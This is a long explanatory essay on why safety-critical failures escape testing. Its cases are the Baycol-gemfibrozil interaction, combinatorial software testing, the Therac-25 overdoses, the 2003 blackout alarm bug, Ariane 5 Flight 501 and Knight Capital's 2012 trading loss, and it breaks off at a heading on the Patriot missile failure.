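Bayer's cholesterol drug cerivastatin (Baycol), like other statins, could occasionally cause rhabdomyolysis, in which muscle breaks down and releases substances that can make the kidneys fail. Gemfibrozil, an older drug for blood fats, blocks one of the enzymes that clear cerivastatin from the body. Doctors had already reported rhabdomyolysis in patients who took gemfibrozil with another statin, lovastatin, so cerivastatin and gemfibrozil were an obvious pair to test before approval.

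The FDA approved cerivastatin in June 1997, and American sales began in February 1998. In *Potential for Conflict of Interest in the Evaluation of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions*, Psaty, Furberg and colleagues (2004) used documents made public by a Texas lawsuit to reconstruct what Bayer knew. The documents may give an incomplete picture, but they show that by 28 May 1998 Bayer had six American reports of rhabdomyolysis or similar muscle damage, and that five of the patients had also taken gemfibrozil.

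If only 1.5% of cerivastatin users took gemfibrozil, as Psaty and colleagues assume, the chance that at least five of six randomly chosen users took it is about 1 in 220 million (6 × 0.015⁵ × 0.985 + 0.015⁶). Even if 10% took it, the chance would be only about 1 in 18,000.

Backman and colleagues later measured the interaction in ten people, who took gemfibrozil for three days and then a single 0.3 mg dose of cerivastatin. Gemfibrozil cut the clearance of cerivastatin by about 82%, which raised their exposure to about 5.6 times what it was without gemfibrozil, equivalent to a dose of 1.7 mg. Bayer already had results from a trial of 1.6 mg a day, in which about 12% of patients had severe rises in an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle. In August 1999 a company committee decided not to publish that trial.

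Psaty and colleagues say that Bayer could have done a study like Backman's within weeks of the first reports. A company committee recommended one in December 1999, and the results came in April 2001.

In July 1998 Bayer changed the label to advise doctors generally to avoid prescribing cerivastatin with gemfibrozil, and in December 1999 it told them never to do so. Gemfibrozil users made up 63% of confirmed rhabdomyolysis cases in the six months to August 1999, 70% in the next six months and 62% from March to July 2000. Psaty and colleagues conclude that the warnings had little effect. Cases with gemfibrozil did fall between the last two periods, from 91 to 34, but cases without it also fell, from 39 to 21, so a change in sales or reporting may account for much of the drop. Bayer's *Market withdrawal of Baycol (cerivastatin)* (2001) told doctors that the company was stopping sales because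 they had continued to prescribe the two drugs together.

Bayer withdrew cerivastatin in August 2001, after three and a half years on the American market. *Bayer withdrawing drug from market* (2001) reports that the company at first left the drug on sale in Japan, where gemfibrozil was not sold. The FDA knew of 31 deaths in the United States, and 12 of those patients had taken gemfibrozil. Most of the deaths would therefore have happened even if everyone had followed the warning against combining the two drugs. Bayer's own analysis showed that, even without gemfibrozil, doctors reported rhabdomyolysis about 20 times as often per prescription for cerivastatin as for atorvastatin, a competing statin.

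### Half a million pairs of drugs

A thousand drugs can form 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs. Testing each pair on six volunteers, as Honig did with terfenadine and ketoconazole, would take about three million people. The same drugs can form about 166 million triples, and testing those would take about a billion people. A patient who takes ten drugs is exposed to 45 pairs and 120 triples.

Most of these combinations are harmless, and researchers can find many of the harmful ones by studying one drug at a time. Six CYP enzymes process more than 90% of existing drugs, according to *The Challenges of Predicting Drug-Induced QTc Prolongation in Humans*. Chemists can mix a drug with each enzyme in the laboratory and measure how quickly the enzyme removes it and whether the drug slows the enzyme's work on a standard substance. Making both measurements for 1,000 drugs and six enzymes takes 12,000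 measurements, while testing every pair of drugs would take 499,500 trials. If one drug strongly blocks CYP3A4 and another relies on that enzyme for its removal, researchers can predict an interaction without testing the pair. They can then test the most worrying pairs on a few volunteers.

The method can miss dangerous interactions in several ways. A screen limited to the six CYP enzymes would have missed the interaction behind the sorivudine deaths, because the enzyme involved, DPD, is not one of the six. Even a screen that included DPD would have missed it if chemists had tested only sorivudine and not the substance that gut bacteria make from it. The screen also predicts how far a drug's level will rise, but not what harm the higher level will do. For terfenadine, researchers also needed to know about hERG. Two drugs can also interact without affecting each other's levels, for example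 if both slow the heart.

Researchers can also give priority to pairs that patients are likely to take together. Cancer patients get shingles, people with allergies get throat infections, and doctors prescribe statins and gemfibrozil for related problems. Patients were therefore far more likely to take these dangerous pairs than random pairs from a list of 1,000 drugs.

### Testing combinations in software

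Software developers also face more combinations of settings and inputs than they can test. A program with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values has 10²⁰ possible combinations. Changes to a product can also interact, as in a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model whose parts had each tested well.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, asked how many conditions must hold at once to trigger a real failure. They studied 329 error reports from a NASA system for handling scientific data and compared them with earlier work on other software. Kuhn (2012) describes a failure that requires two conditions. A device fails when its altitude setting is zero and its flow is below 2.2 litres a minute, but neither condition causes the failure alone.

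In all the software reviewed, a single condition triggered many of the failures, and no failure required more than six. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered over 70% of failures. In recalled medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have found 97% of the faults whose triggers investigators could identify. These devices were already in use, so their makers' tests had missed some fairly simple combinations.

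Testers can use this finding because one test covers many combinations at once. For example, a program with three on/off settings has eight possible configurations, but four tests can cover every on/off combination of any two settings.

| Test | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

In a table called a covering array, any two columns contain all four possibilities: both off, both on, and each one on without the other. The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of settings. For ten on-off settings, LogiGear Magazine gives an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of any three settings, whereas testing everything would take 1,024. For the program with 20 inputs, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover all 48 million combinations of four values.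 Finding the smallest array is a very hard mathematical problem, as IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* explains, but software can find reasonably small ones.

Drug researchers cannot copy this method directly, because it would be unethical to give a volunteer 20 unnecessary drugs to test the 190 pairs among them. A software tester can set 20 inputs at once and restart the program if it crashes.

Covering arrays rest on the assumption that no fault needs more conditions than the array covers. An array that covers combinations of four conditions can miss a fault that needs five. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the necessary number in advance, and recommend covering combinations of four to six, depending on how reliable the software has to be. Testers must also be able to list the inputs and divide each one's values into groups that the program treats alike. The method may work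 poorly when a failure depends on the order of events, because an array specifies which values occur together but not their order.

The evidence for the limit of six comes from failures that people had seen and explained. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls had enough information to count the conditions. Complicated failures are harder to reproduce, so they may be more common among the other 233. A fault that needs eight conditions may also occur so rarely that no user has encountered it. Kuhn, in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from NIST, the American standards institute where he worked, says the method cannot guarantee finding every defect. The method is still a large improvement on testing settings one at a time, which would miss even the faults that need only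 two conditions.

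## The Therac-25 and faults that depend on timing

A test can use the right inputs and still miss a fault that appears only when those inputs arrive at a particular moment. Many programs run several tasks at once, and these tasks read and change the same data. If some orderings of the tasks' steps give a wrong result and others don't, the program has a race condition. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and two tasks of twenty steps in about 138 billion. Small differences in timing usually decide which order occurs, so a test may fail once and then pass every time somebody repeats it.

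The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

### Two beams and a turntable

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, installed eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. The machine produced a narrow, intense beam of electrons. For tumours near the surface, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, the beam hit a target that gave off X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter called a flattener. The flattener made the dose even but absorbed much of the radiation, so an X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of an electron treatment.

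The spreading magnets, the target and the flattener sat on a turntable, which the computer rotated to put the right equipment in the beam's path. A third position held a mirror, which staff used with an ordinary light to line up the patient while the beam was off. The main danger was that the machine might fire at X-ray strength with the magnets or the mirror in the beam's path. The strong beam would then reach the patient without passing through the target and flattener.

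A single treatment usually delivered about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and 1,000 rads to the whole body can be fatal. The overdoses were far larger, although they hit small areas of the body.

| Date | Hospital | Estimated dose, in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, perhaps twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of her cancer in November |
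| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but probably much lower than in 1987 | Skin ulcer and grafts; minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of the overdose after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Brain injury; died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Already terminally ill; died in April of complications from the overdose |

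Investigators traced both Tyler overdoses to one software fault and the 1987 Yakima overdose to another. Nobody established what caused the first three overdoses. Leveson and Turner think software was probably responsible at Hamilton too, because the machine's behaviour and the injury resembled those at Yakima.

### A correction made within eight seconds

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when the prescription called for electrons. It was a common slip, because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e", and pressed the return key several times to accept the other values. (AECL had added this shortcut after operators complained that entering the data took too long.) Inside the computer, several tasks were running at once:

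1. When the cursor first reached the bottom line of the screen, the program recorded that data entry was complete. The task that prepared the beam looked up the settings for X-rays.
2. That task then began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds. While it waited, it called a delay routine several times.
3. The delay routine was supposed to check whether the operator had edited the prescription. But it checked only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first run. For the rest of the eight seconds, it ignored any edits.
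4. The operator changed the mode to electrons and returned to the bottom line before the eight seconds were up. A separate task read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. Once the magnets were ready, the preparation task found data entry marked as complete and moved on, still using the X-ray settings.

The screen showed the corrected prescription and the words "beam ready". The program does not seem to have checked whether the beam settings matched the turntable's position.

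When the operator turned on the beam, it overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose, so the machine displayed 6 units instead of the 202 she had ordered. It also displayed "Malfunction 54", which a sheet on the machine explained only as a "dose input 2" error. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, AECL had expected to use these messages only during its own development work. The machine classed the problem as minor and let the operator resume with a single key. She was used to frequent harmless stops, so she pressed it. The patient was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

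### How staff at Tyler reproduced the fault

Two AECL engineers spent the next day testing the machine and could not produce Malfunction 54. They suggested an electrical problem, but an independent firm found none, and the hospital resumed treatments on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient and saw the same message.

This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service immediately. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and after much effort the two of them produced the message again. They found that it depended on how quickly they edited the prescription. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. The next day, AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

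People investigating an accident tend to work slowly and check each step. Leveson and Turner's account implies that the program would have noticed an edit still in progress when the magnets were ready, and so would have caught a slow tester's change. (They relied on AECL's description of the code, which they say leaves some questions unanswered.) The operator was fast because she was experienced, which made her more likely than a cautious tester to trigger the fault.

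### A counter that returned to zero

At Yakima in January 1987, an operator moved the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable to the treatment position.

While preparing a treatment, the program ran a set-up routine several hundred times. The routine checked the turntable only if a one-byte variable was not zero. The programmer made the routine add 1 to this variable on every pass, although setting it to 1 would have been enough. A byte can't hold a number above 255, so the variable returned to 0 on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to give the command at that moment. The machine fired at full strength with the mirror in the beam's path, and displayed no dose. After it paused, he resumed the treatment, which probably doubled the overdose.

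AECL's repair was to give the variable a fixed value other than zero.

### How often a narrow window is hit

The number of treatments the machines gave is unknown, but a rough calculation shows why hospitals could encounter a fault that tests had missed. Suppose each of the eleven machines gave 20 treatments a day on 250 days a year, or 55,000 a year in total. If a fast correction caused an overdose once in 50,000 treatments, there would be about one overdose a year.

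| Treatments | Chance of at least one overdose |
|---|---|
| 1,000, in a short test | 2% |
| 5,000, at one hospital in a year | 10% |
| 10,800, in 2,700 hours at four an hour | 19% |
| 55,000, at all the hospitals in a year | 67% |
| 150,000, at all the hospitals in nearly three years | 95% |

The third row uses 2,700 hours, the only figure AECL gave for its testing. Its quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for that long, then explained that he meant hours of use.

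The calculation assumes that testers type as fast as hospital staff. The average also hides differences between operators. The hospital in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients in two years without a serious accident, and then two occurred within three weeks, both with the same operator.

The counter fault must have caused an overdose on fewer than one in 256 "set" commands, even though one pass in 256 skipped the check. Staff normally gave this command for every treatment, so a rate of one in 256 would have meant over 200 overdoses a year across the eleven machines. Presumably the command had to arrive within a small part of a pass, or some other condition also had to hold.

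### What the Therac-20's interlocks had concealed

The Therac-20, an earlier machine that AECL had developed with the French company CGR, had the same editing fault in its software. But it also had interlocks, safety devices that worked independently of the software and physically prevented the beam from turning on when something was wrong.

Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers as often as three times a week when a new class of students began using it, then went months without doing so. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, he found by experiment that certain editing sequences blew the fuses. The students made many different mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, so they tested the program more widely than trained operators did.

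The fault had therefore been blowing fuses in Chicago since the Therac-20 arrived, but a blown fuse looked like a nuisance. When AECL designed the Therac-25, it left out some of the Therac-20's hardware interlocks and relied on software checks. It also reused some Therac-20 routines, which its quality assurance manager apparently did not know until after the accidents. The Therac-20's good safety record was evidence that the software and interlocks were safe together, but much weaker evidence that the software was safe alone.

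After the accidents, AECL added a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single abnormally strong pulse, whatever the software is doing. Previously, the machine shut off the beam only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. Such a circuit can protect patients from faults that nobody has found. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote in 1987 that the agency could not be certain that AECL had removed every dangerous software fault, but was confident that the new safeguards would prevent catastrophic consequences. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use. Such backups may no longer protect against software faults.

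### AECL's estimates and its replies to hospitals

In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying either figure. AECL excluded remaining programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, so the probabilities apparently covered only hardware failures.

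After the Hamilton overdose, AECL could not reproduce the malfunction. It suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position and redesigned that part of the machine. It then told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", although it told the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. That December, a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn. Staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, but they did not. The hospital's physicist later explained that, because of the claimed improvement, staff had not believed she was overdosed.

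AECL's replies also made each hospital think its case was unique. In June 1985 the physicist at Marietta asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers said it could not. In February 1986 the company told Yakima that no malfunction could have caused the burn and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. By then it had investigated the Hamilton case, and the Marietta patient had sued. Hager says AECL told him in March that it knew of no overdoses. A problem with the "cursor up" key had also appeared at two clinics in 1985, and AECL thought it had fixed the problem. Leveson and Turner could not establish whether it was related to the Tyler fault.

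Both timing faults were latent when the machines entered service, and competent testers could have missed them. But AECL knew from July 1985 of an overdose it could not explain, and the machines injured four more patients after that. AECL could have acted without knowing the exact fault. A consultant recommended an independent turntable sensor in September 1985, and Canadian regulators asked for one in November. An interlock using that sensor would probably have prevented the 1987 Yakima overdose, because the turntable was in the wrong position. It might not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in the right position for the corrected prescription but the beam was wrong.

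### The alarm failure of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout affected 50 million people in eight American states and Canada. One contributor was a race condition in an alarm program made by GE Energy and used by FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that two processes could write to the same data structure at once, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Unprocessed events piled up, and the server failed within half an hour. The backup server failed too.

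The alarms stopped at about 2:14 p.m., according to Electric Energy Online, and the operators did not know, because a failed alarm system looked the same from the control room as a grid with no problems. Three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down, and the operators discounted phone calls warning them of trouble. The software fault only partly explains the blackout. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the industry's reliability council, attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of the organisations involved, including poor control of trees near power lines.

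GE's engineers took about eight weeks to identify the fault, which could occur only within a window measured in milliseconds. They searched about a million lines of code and finally reproduced the crash by feeding alarms to the program while inserting delays, which slowed it down and widened the window. At Tyler, Hager had needed to type faster to hit the window.

A GE manager said the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the fault, and doubted that more testing would have found it. By the rule of three, that record put the upper bound on the failure rate at about one per million hours. More than 100 utilities used the system. If each ran one copy continuously, together they would accumulate about 900,000 hours a year, so the record was compatible with nearly one such failure a year across all of them.

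### What model checking and schedule testing can find

Inserting delays is a crude way to change the order of events. In systematic schedule testing, a tool decides which task runs at each step and works through many orders. Testers usually limit how often it may switch between tasks, because the number of orders is so large. For two tasks of ten steps each, only 182 of the 184,756 orders involve three switches or fewer. A limited search works well when a race needs only one or two badly placed switches, but it can miss a race that needs more. Testers also have to choose the right inputs, because no order will reveal the Therac-25's editing fault if nobody edits the prescription.

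Model checking covers more possibilities by using a simplified model of the system. An engineer states what must never happen, such as an X-ray beam firing without the flattener in place, and a program checks every state the model can reach for a violation. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) says model checking would have revealed the Therac-25's defects.

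Whether model checking finds the fault depends on what the model includes. Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, modelled the Therac-20 and the Therac-25. Both models passed standard model checking when the operator followed the normal procedure of choosing a mode, pressing enter, waiting for "beam ready" and firing. The race condition appeared only when the model allowed departures from this procedure. An operator who changed from electrons to X-rays, the reverse of the Tyler correction, could then fire the Therac-25's beam before the flattener was in place. The Therac-20's interlocks prevented this, and blocking the Therac-25's keyboard until the turntable was ready made its model as robust as the Therac-20's.

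Meira-Góes and colleagues built a tool that finds which departures are safe, so engineers do not have to guess the dangerous one. But the number of possible sets of departures grows exponentially with the size of the model of the operator's behaviour. Their Therac-25 model also has no counter, so it could not reveal the Yakima fault. An engineer who added the counter but modelled it as a number that only grows would also miss the fault, which occurs when the counter returns to zero.

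*End to End Verification and Validation with SPIN* (2013) used several models to check pacemaker designs with a model checker called SPIN and found race conditions, some of which a single model would have missed. For data structures that several tasks share, *Mechanized Metatheory of Forward Reasoning for End-to-End Linearizability Proofs* (2025) recommends proving mathematically that an algorithm works for every possible order of steps and having a computer check the proof. This could help prevent faults like the one in Ohio if the installed program matches the algorithm in the proof.

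## Ariane 5, Knight Capital and old code in new conditions

AECL reused software from the Therac-20 in a machine without the interlocks that had contained the software's faults. Two later failures also began with old code in new conditions. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 exploded on its first flight because of software that had worked well on Ariane 4. In 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost $460 million after an update reactivated code that the company had stopped using nine years earlier.

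### How Ariane 5 lost its guidance

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) gives the findings of the inquiry board that Lions chaired for the European and French space agencies. The fault was in the inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer to calculate the rocket's orientation and movement. It sends these to the main computer, which steers the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems with identical hardware and software, one in use and one running as a backup.

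Before launch, each unit has to align itself by finding north and the direction of gravity while the rocket stands still. On Ariane 5 the alignment routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, although its results were meaningless by then. One result, the horizontal bias, depended on the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed. The program calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. When the value grew too large to convert, the computer raised an error instead of rolling over to zero and carrying on, as the car-park counter described earlier did. The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error.

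| Seconds after main engine ignition began | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The units enter flight mode, with 50 seconds of alignment still to run |
| About 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The horizontal bias is too large to convert, and the backup unit shuts down |
| About 36.75 | The active unit shuts down for the same reason |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up and its self-destruct system fires |
| 47 | The alignment routine would have stopped |

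The main computer could not switch to the backup unit, because the same fault had just disabled it. The active unit was transmitting a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer therefore swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore off the boosters. If the alignment routine had run for 39 seconds instead of 50, it would have stopped just before the fault occurred.

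The 50 seconds were left over from earlier Ariane rockets. If controllers halted an Ariane 4 countdown in the last few seconds, a full realignment would take at least 45 minutes, and they might miss a short launch window. Keeping the routine running until the ground equipment had regained control let them restart the countdown quickly. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the routine, but its developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. Lions presumed the developers thought it unwise to change software that worked. That is often sensible, because changes introduce errors of their own, as Adams found at IBM.

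### Why the conversion was unprotected

The developers checked every operation that could raise an error of this kind and found seven variables that might be too large to convert. Protecting a variable takes computing time, and they wanted to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity, so they protected only four. They reasoned that each of the other three, including the horizontal bias, either was physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

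On Ariane 4 the horizontal bias stayed safely below the limit, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three unprotected variables. The code did not refer to the reasons for leaving them unprotected, which an outside reviewer would have had trouble finding in the project's many documents.

When Ariane's engineers designed the shutdown rule, they also assumed that faults would be random hardware failures, which are unlikely to strike two units at once. Turning off a faulty unit and using its twin made sense for such failures, but not for a design fault that both units shared. Both computers were healthy when they shut down, and Lions suggested that they could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation.

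### Why the tests did not include the real flight

Engineers had two main opportunities to find the fault. The first was testing the inertial unit by itself. They rigorously tested its resistance to environmental stresses, beyond the levels they expected on Ariane 5, but never ran it through a simulated Ariane 5 countdown and flight. The companies had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the testers had no requirement to test against. Engineers cannot reproduce the accelerations of a launch in a laboratory, but they can feed the unit simulated accelerometer signals while a turntable rotates it. Lions concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault.

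The second opportunity was a simulation facility where engineers ran many complete flights with much of the real equipment connected. They had planned to connect the inertial units too and feed them artificial signals. In 1992 they decided to use software models of the units instead, for four reasons:

- They regarded the units as fully qualified by their own tests.
- The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough to check the navigation software.
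- They could simulate a unit's failure only with a model.
- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which made them hard to connect.

Lions accepted that these arguments were technically valid, but thought the engineers should have given up some precision to test the whole system. A model of a unit does what its authors believe the unit does, so it is unlikely to contain a fault they don't know about. The system testers relied on the unit's own tests, which had left out the trajectory.

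After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the unit's software with data from the flight. The failure was close to certain on the new trajectory, unlike a drug reaction that affects 1 patient in 10,000, so one realistic test would probably have found it.

### What kind of error was it?

Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, collected the explanations he had heard and found that specialists tended to blame their own specialism. Programmers blamed the unprotected conversion, designers the shutdown rule, requirements engineers the unnecessary routine, test engineers the missing tests, and project managers the poor reviews. (He added that these were all researchers, and that practitioners were much less eager to accept the blame.)

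Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the Ariane 5 failure a "reuse specification error". They thought the developers had made a reasonable compromise for Ariane 4 but had not attached its conditions to the code. They wanted every reusable piece of software to carry a "contract" stating what its inputs must satisfy and what it then guarantees. The conversion routine would have begun with a line requiring the horizontal bias to be no greater than a stated maximum. Anyone reusing it on Ariane 5 would then have had to check that the new rocket met this condition. Jézéquel and Meyer thought this check would probably have prevented the accident. Meyer had designed a programming language, Eiffel, with such contracts built in.

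Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, disagreed with Jézéquel and Meyer. He wrote flight control software for military aircraft at Lockheed Martin, and he doubted that the developers would have written a contract for an event they considered so improbable. They might also have written it wrongly. Jézéquel and Meyer's own example set no lower limit and started from an integer, although the error occurred while the program was converting a floating-point number to an integer. Even a correct contract would not have helped reviewers who did not have the Ariane 5 trajectory, and switching on automatic checks during testing would not have exposed the fault, because the tests did not include that trajectory. Garlington argued that a test of the integrated system would have revealed the fault without any change to the code.

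Jézéquel replied in an online discussion that he and Meyer had never claimed that contracts were necessary or sufficient. They meant that engineers must check a component's specification before using it somewhere new. Dewar, an advocate of the rival language Ada who also took part, agreed that clear specifications are valuable. He found the case for Eiffel unconvincing because, he argued, correcting any one of the failures that led to the accident would have prevented it.

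Garlington was right that a contract would not have been enough. A written limit on the horizontal bias is useful only if somebody compares it with the values expected in flight, and the companies had agreed to leave out the data for that comparison. But the comparison also needs a written limit, and Lions thought that a declaration of the unit's limitations would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory. He thought every mission-critical device should have such a declaration.

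According to the Lions report, nobody had fully worked out what values the horizontal bias might take after lift-off. The engineers were right that it could not overflow on Ariane 4, but they had not proved it. Jézéquel and Meyer were therefore too generous to the original analysis when they defended the missing protection by saying that engineers need not check for something they have proved impossible.

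*An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997) blames the way engineers gathered the rocket's requirements and sized its on-board computing system, rather than any software error. Nuseibeh preferred to call it a failure of risk management. He thought the developers were right to leave the conversion unprotected at the time, but that the decision became wrong when the requirements changed and nobody reviewed it. His account explains better than the others why competent people missed the fault, although the original decision was less well founded than he suggested.

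### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight handled about 10% of all trading in American listed shares. The markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what went wrong that August in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router took a customer's order, called a parent order, and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges until the parent order was complete. An old function of the router, Power Peg, used a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete. The defect stayed latent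 for seven years because nothing activated Power Peg.

In July 2012, to prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight's developers wrote code to replace Power Peg. They reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" would activate the new function on servers with the new code, but would still activate Power Peg on any server without it.

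Staff began installing the new code on 27 July, on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. Installing software gradually can work as a staged release, but here it probably gave no warning because orders for the exchange's programme would not have arrived until it opened on 1 August.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth activated Power Peg.

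| Result of about 45 minutes' trading | Amount |
|---|---|
| Parent orders that Power Peg processed | 212 |
| Child orders sent | Millions |
| Executions (completed trades) | Over 4 million, in 154 stocks |
| Shares traded | Over 397 million |
| Unwanted net purchases | About $3.5 billion, in 80 stocks |
| Unwanted net short sales | About $3.15 billion, in 74 stocks |
| Knight's eventual loss | Over $460 million |

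That is about 19,000 executions for each parent order, or 1,500 a second.

Knight's staff searched for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the previous version is often a sensible first step when a failure follows an update, but Knight's previous version had been safe only because no orders carried the flag. Incoming orders still carried it after the new code was removed, so those seven servers began to activate Power Peg as well.

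Simple safeguards could have limited the loss. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Many of the unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop trading. When the market opened, senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

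Knight had also had a more general warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices. It fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC judged that Knight could have averted the 2012 losses by having a second person check the installation or by monitoring the emails properly. A retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

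Nobody at Knight seems to have had evidence of the broken counter between 2005 and July 2012, although a test would have produced it. On the last morning, evidence was available an hour and a half before the market opened, but nobody acted on it.

### How far a service record carries over

Failure-free running limits how often a product is likely to fail, but only under the conditions in which it ran. Suppose a program has run 10,000 times without failing. By the rule of three, its failure rate in that job is probably below 0.03%. Now suppose it moves to a new job in which 1% of runs involve conditions it has never met. The record puts no limit on failures in those runs, so all of them might fail. The bound on the overall rate becomes

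0.99 × 0.03% + 0.01 × 100% = 1.03%,

which is 34 times as high. A longer record in the old job would hardly help. Even after a million clean runs, the bound would still be slightly above 1%. For Ariane 5 the unfamiliar share was 100%, because every normal flight would follow the new trajectory.

This is the worst case, and engineers can often do better by showing that the differences between the two jobs don't matter. All reuse depends on some such argument. But a new rocket differs from its predecessor in many ways, and a list of successful flights does not show which differences matter. To tell, engineers need to know why the earlier flights succeeded. Lions recommended that reviewers identify every implicit assumption in the code about the values it would receive, and check each one against the restrictions on the equipment.

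They could also record how close each flight came to failing. A successful Ariane 4 flight looked the same whether the horizontal bias peaked at 1% of the limit or at 90%. If the bias grew roughly in proportion to horizontal velocity, a fivefold increase in velocity would have been safe only if the Ariane 4 peak was below about 6,500, a fifth of the limit. Comparing that number with measurements from earlier flights would have taken little effort.

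Even a long record on the same rocket may not cover an unusual mission. Ariane 5's inertial units are aligned using a set direction, or azimuth, which is 90 degrees for most missions to the orbit that satellites use on their way to a geostationary position. A launch on 25 January 2018 needed 70 degrees, and ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018) attributes its deviation to an incorrect value given to both units. The rocket flew 20 degrees too far south from the first seconds. The standard checks had not caught the mistake, according to Arianespace (2018), which operated the launch. A check that the azimuth was the usual 90 degrees would have passed the incorrect value.

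Knight's servers had an even less informative record than Ariane 4, which had run the alignment routine on every flight. They did not run Power Peg once in seven years of normal trading, so n in the rule of three was zero. Testing the inertial unit on the new trajectory would have exposed Ariane 5's fault, but Knight's new code could have passed all its tests and the loss would still have occurred, because the defect was in the old code it was supposed to replace. Knight needed to have either tested the servers as they stood after the installation or deleted Power Peg in 2003.

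## Software that fails after long running or on particular dates

A program can meet new conditions because time passes, even if nobody changes it or moves it. A small rounding error may grow as the program runs, a counter may reach its limit, or the calendar may reach a date that the program handles wrongly. Most tests miss these conditions because they are too short or take place on ordinary days. But someone who understands the fault can often calculate when it will cause a failure.

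### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

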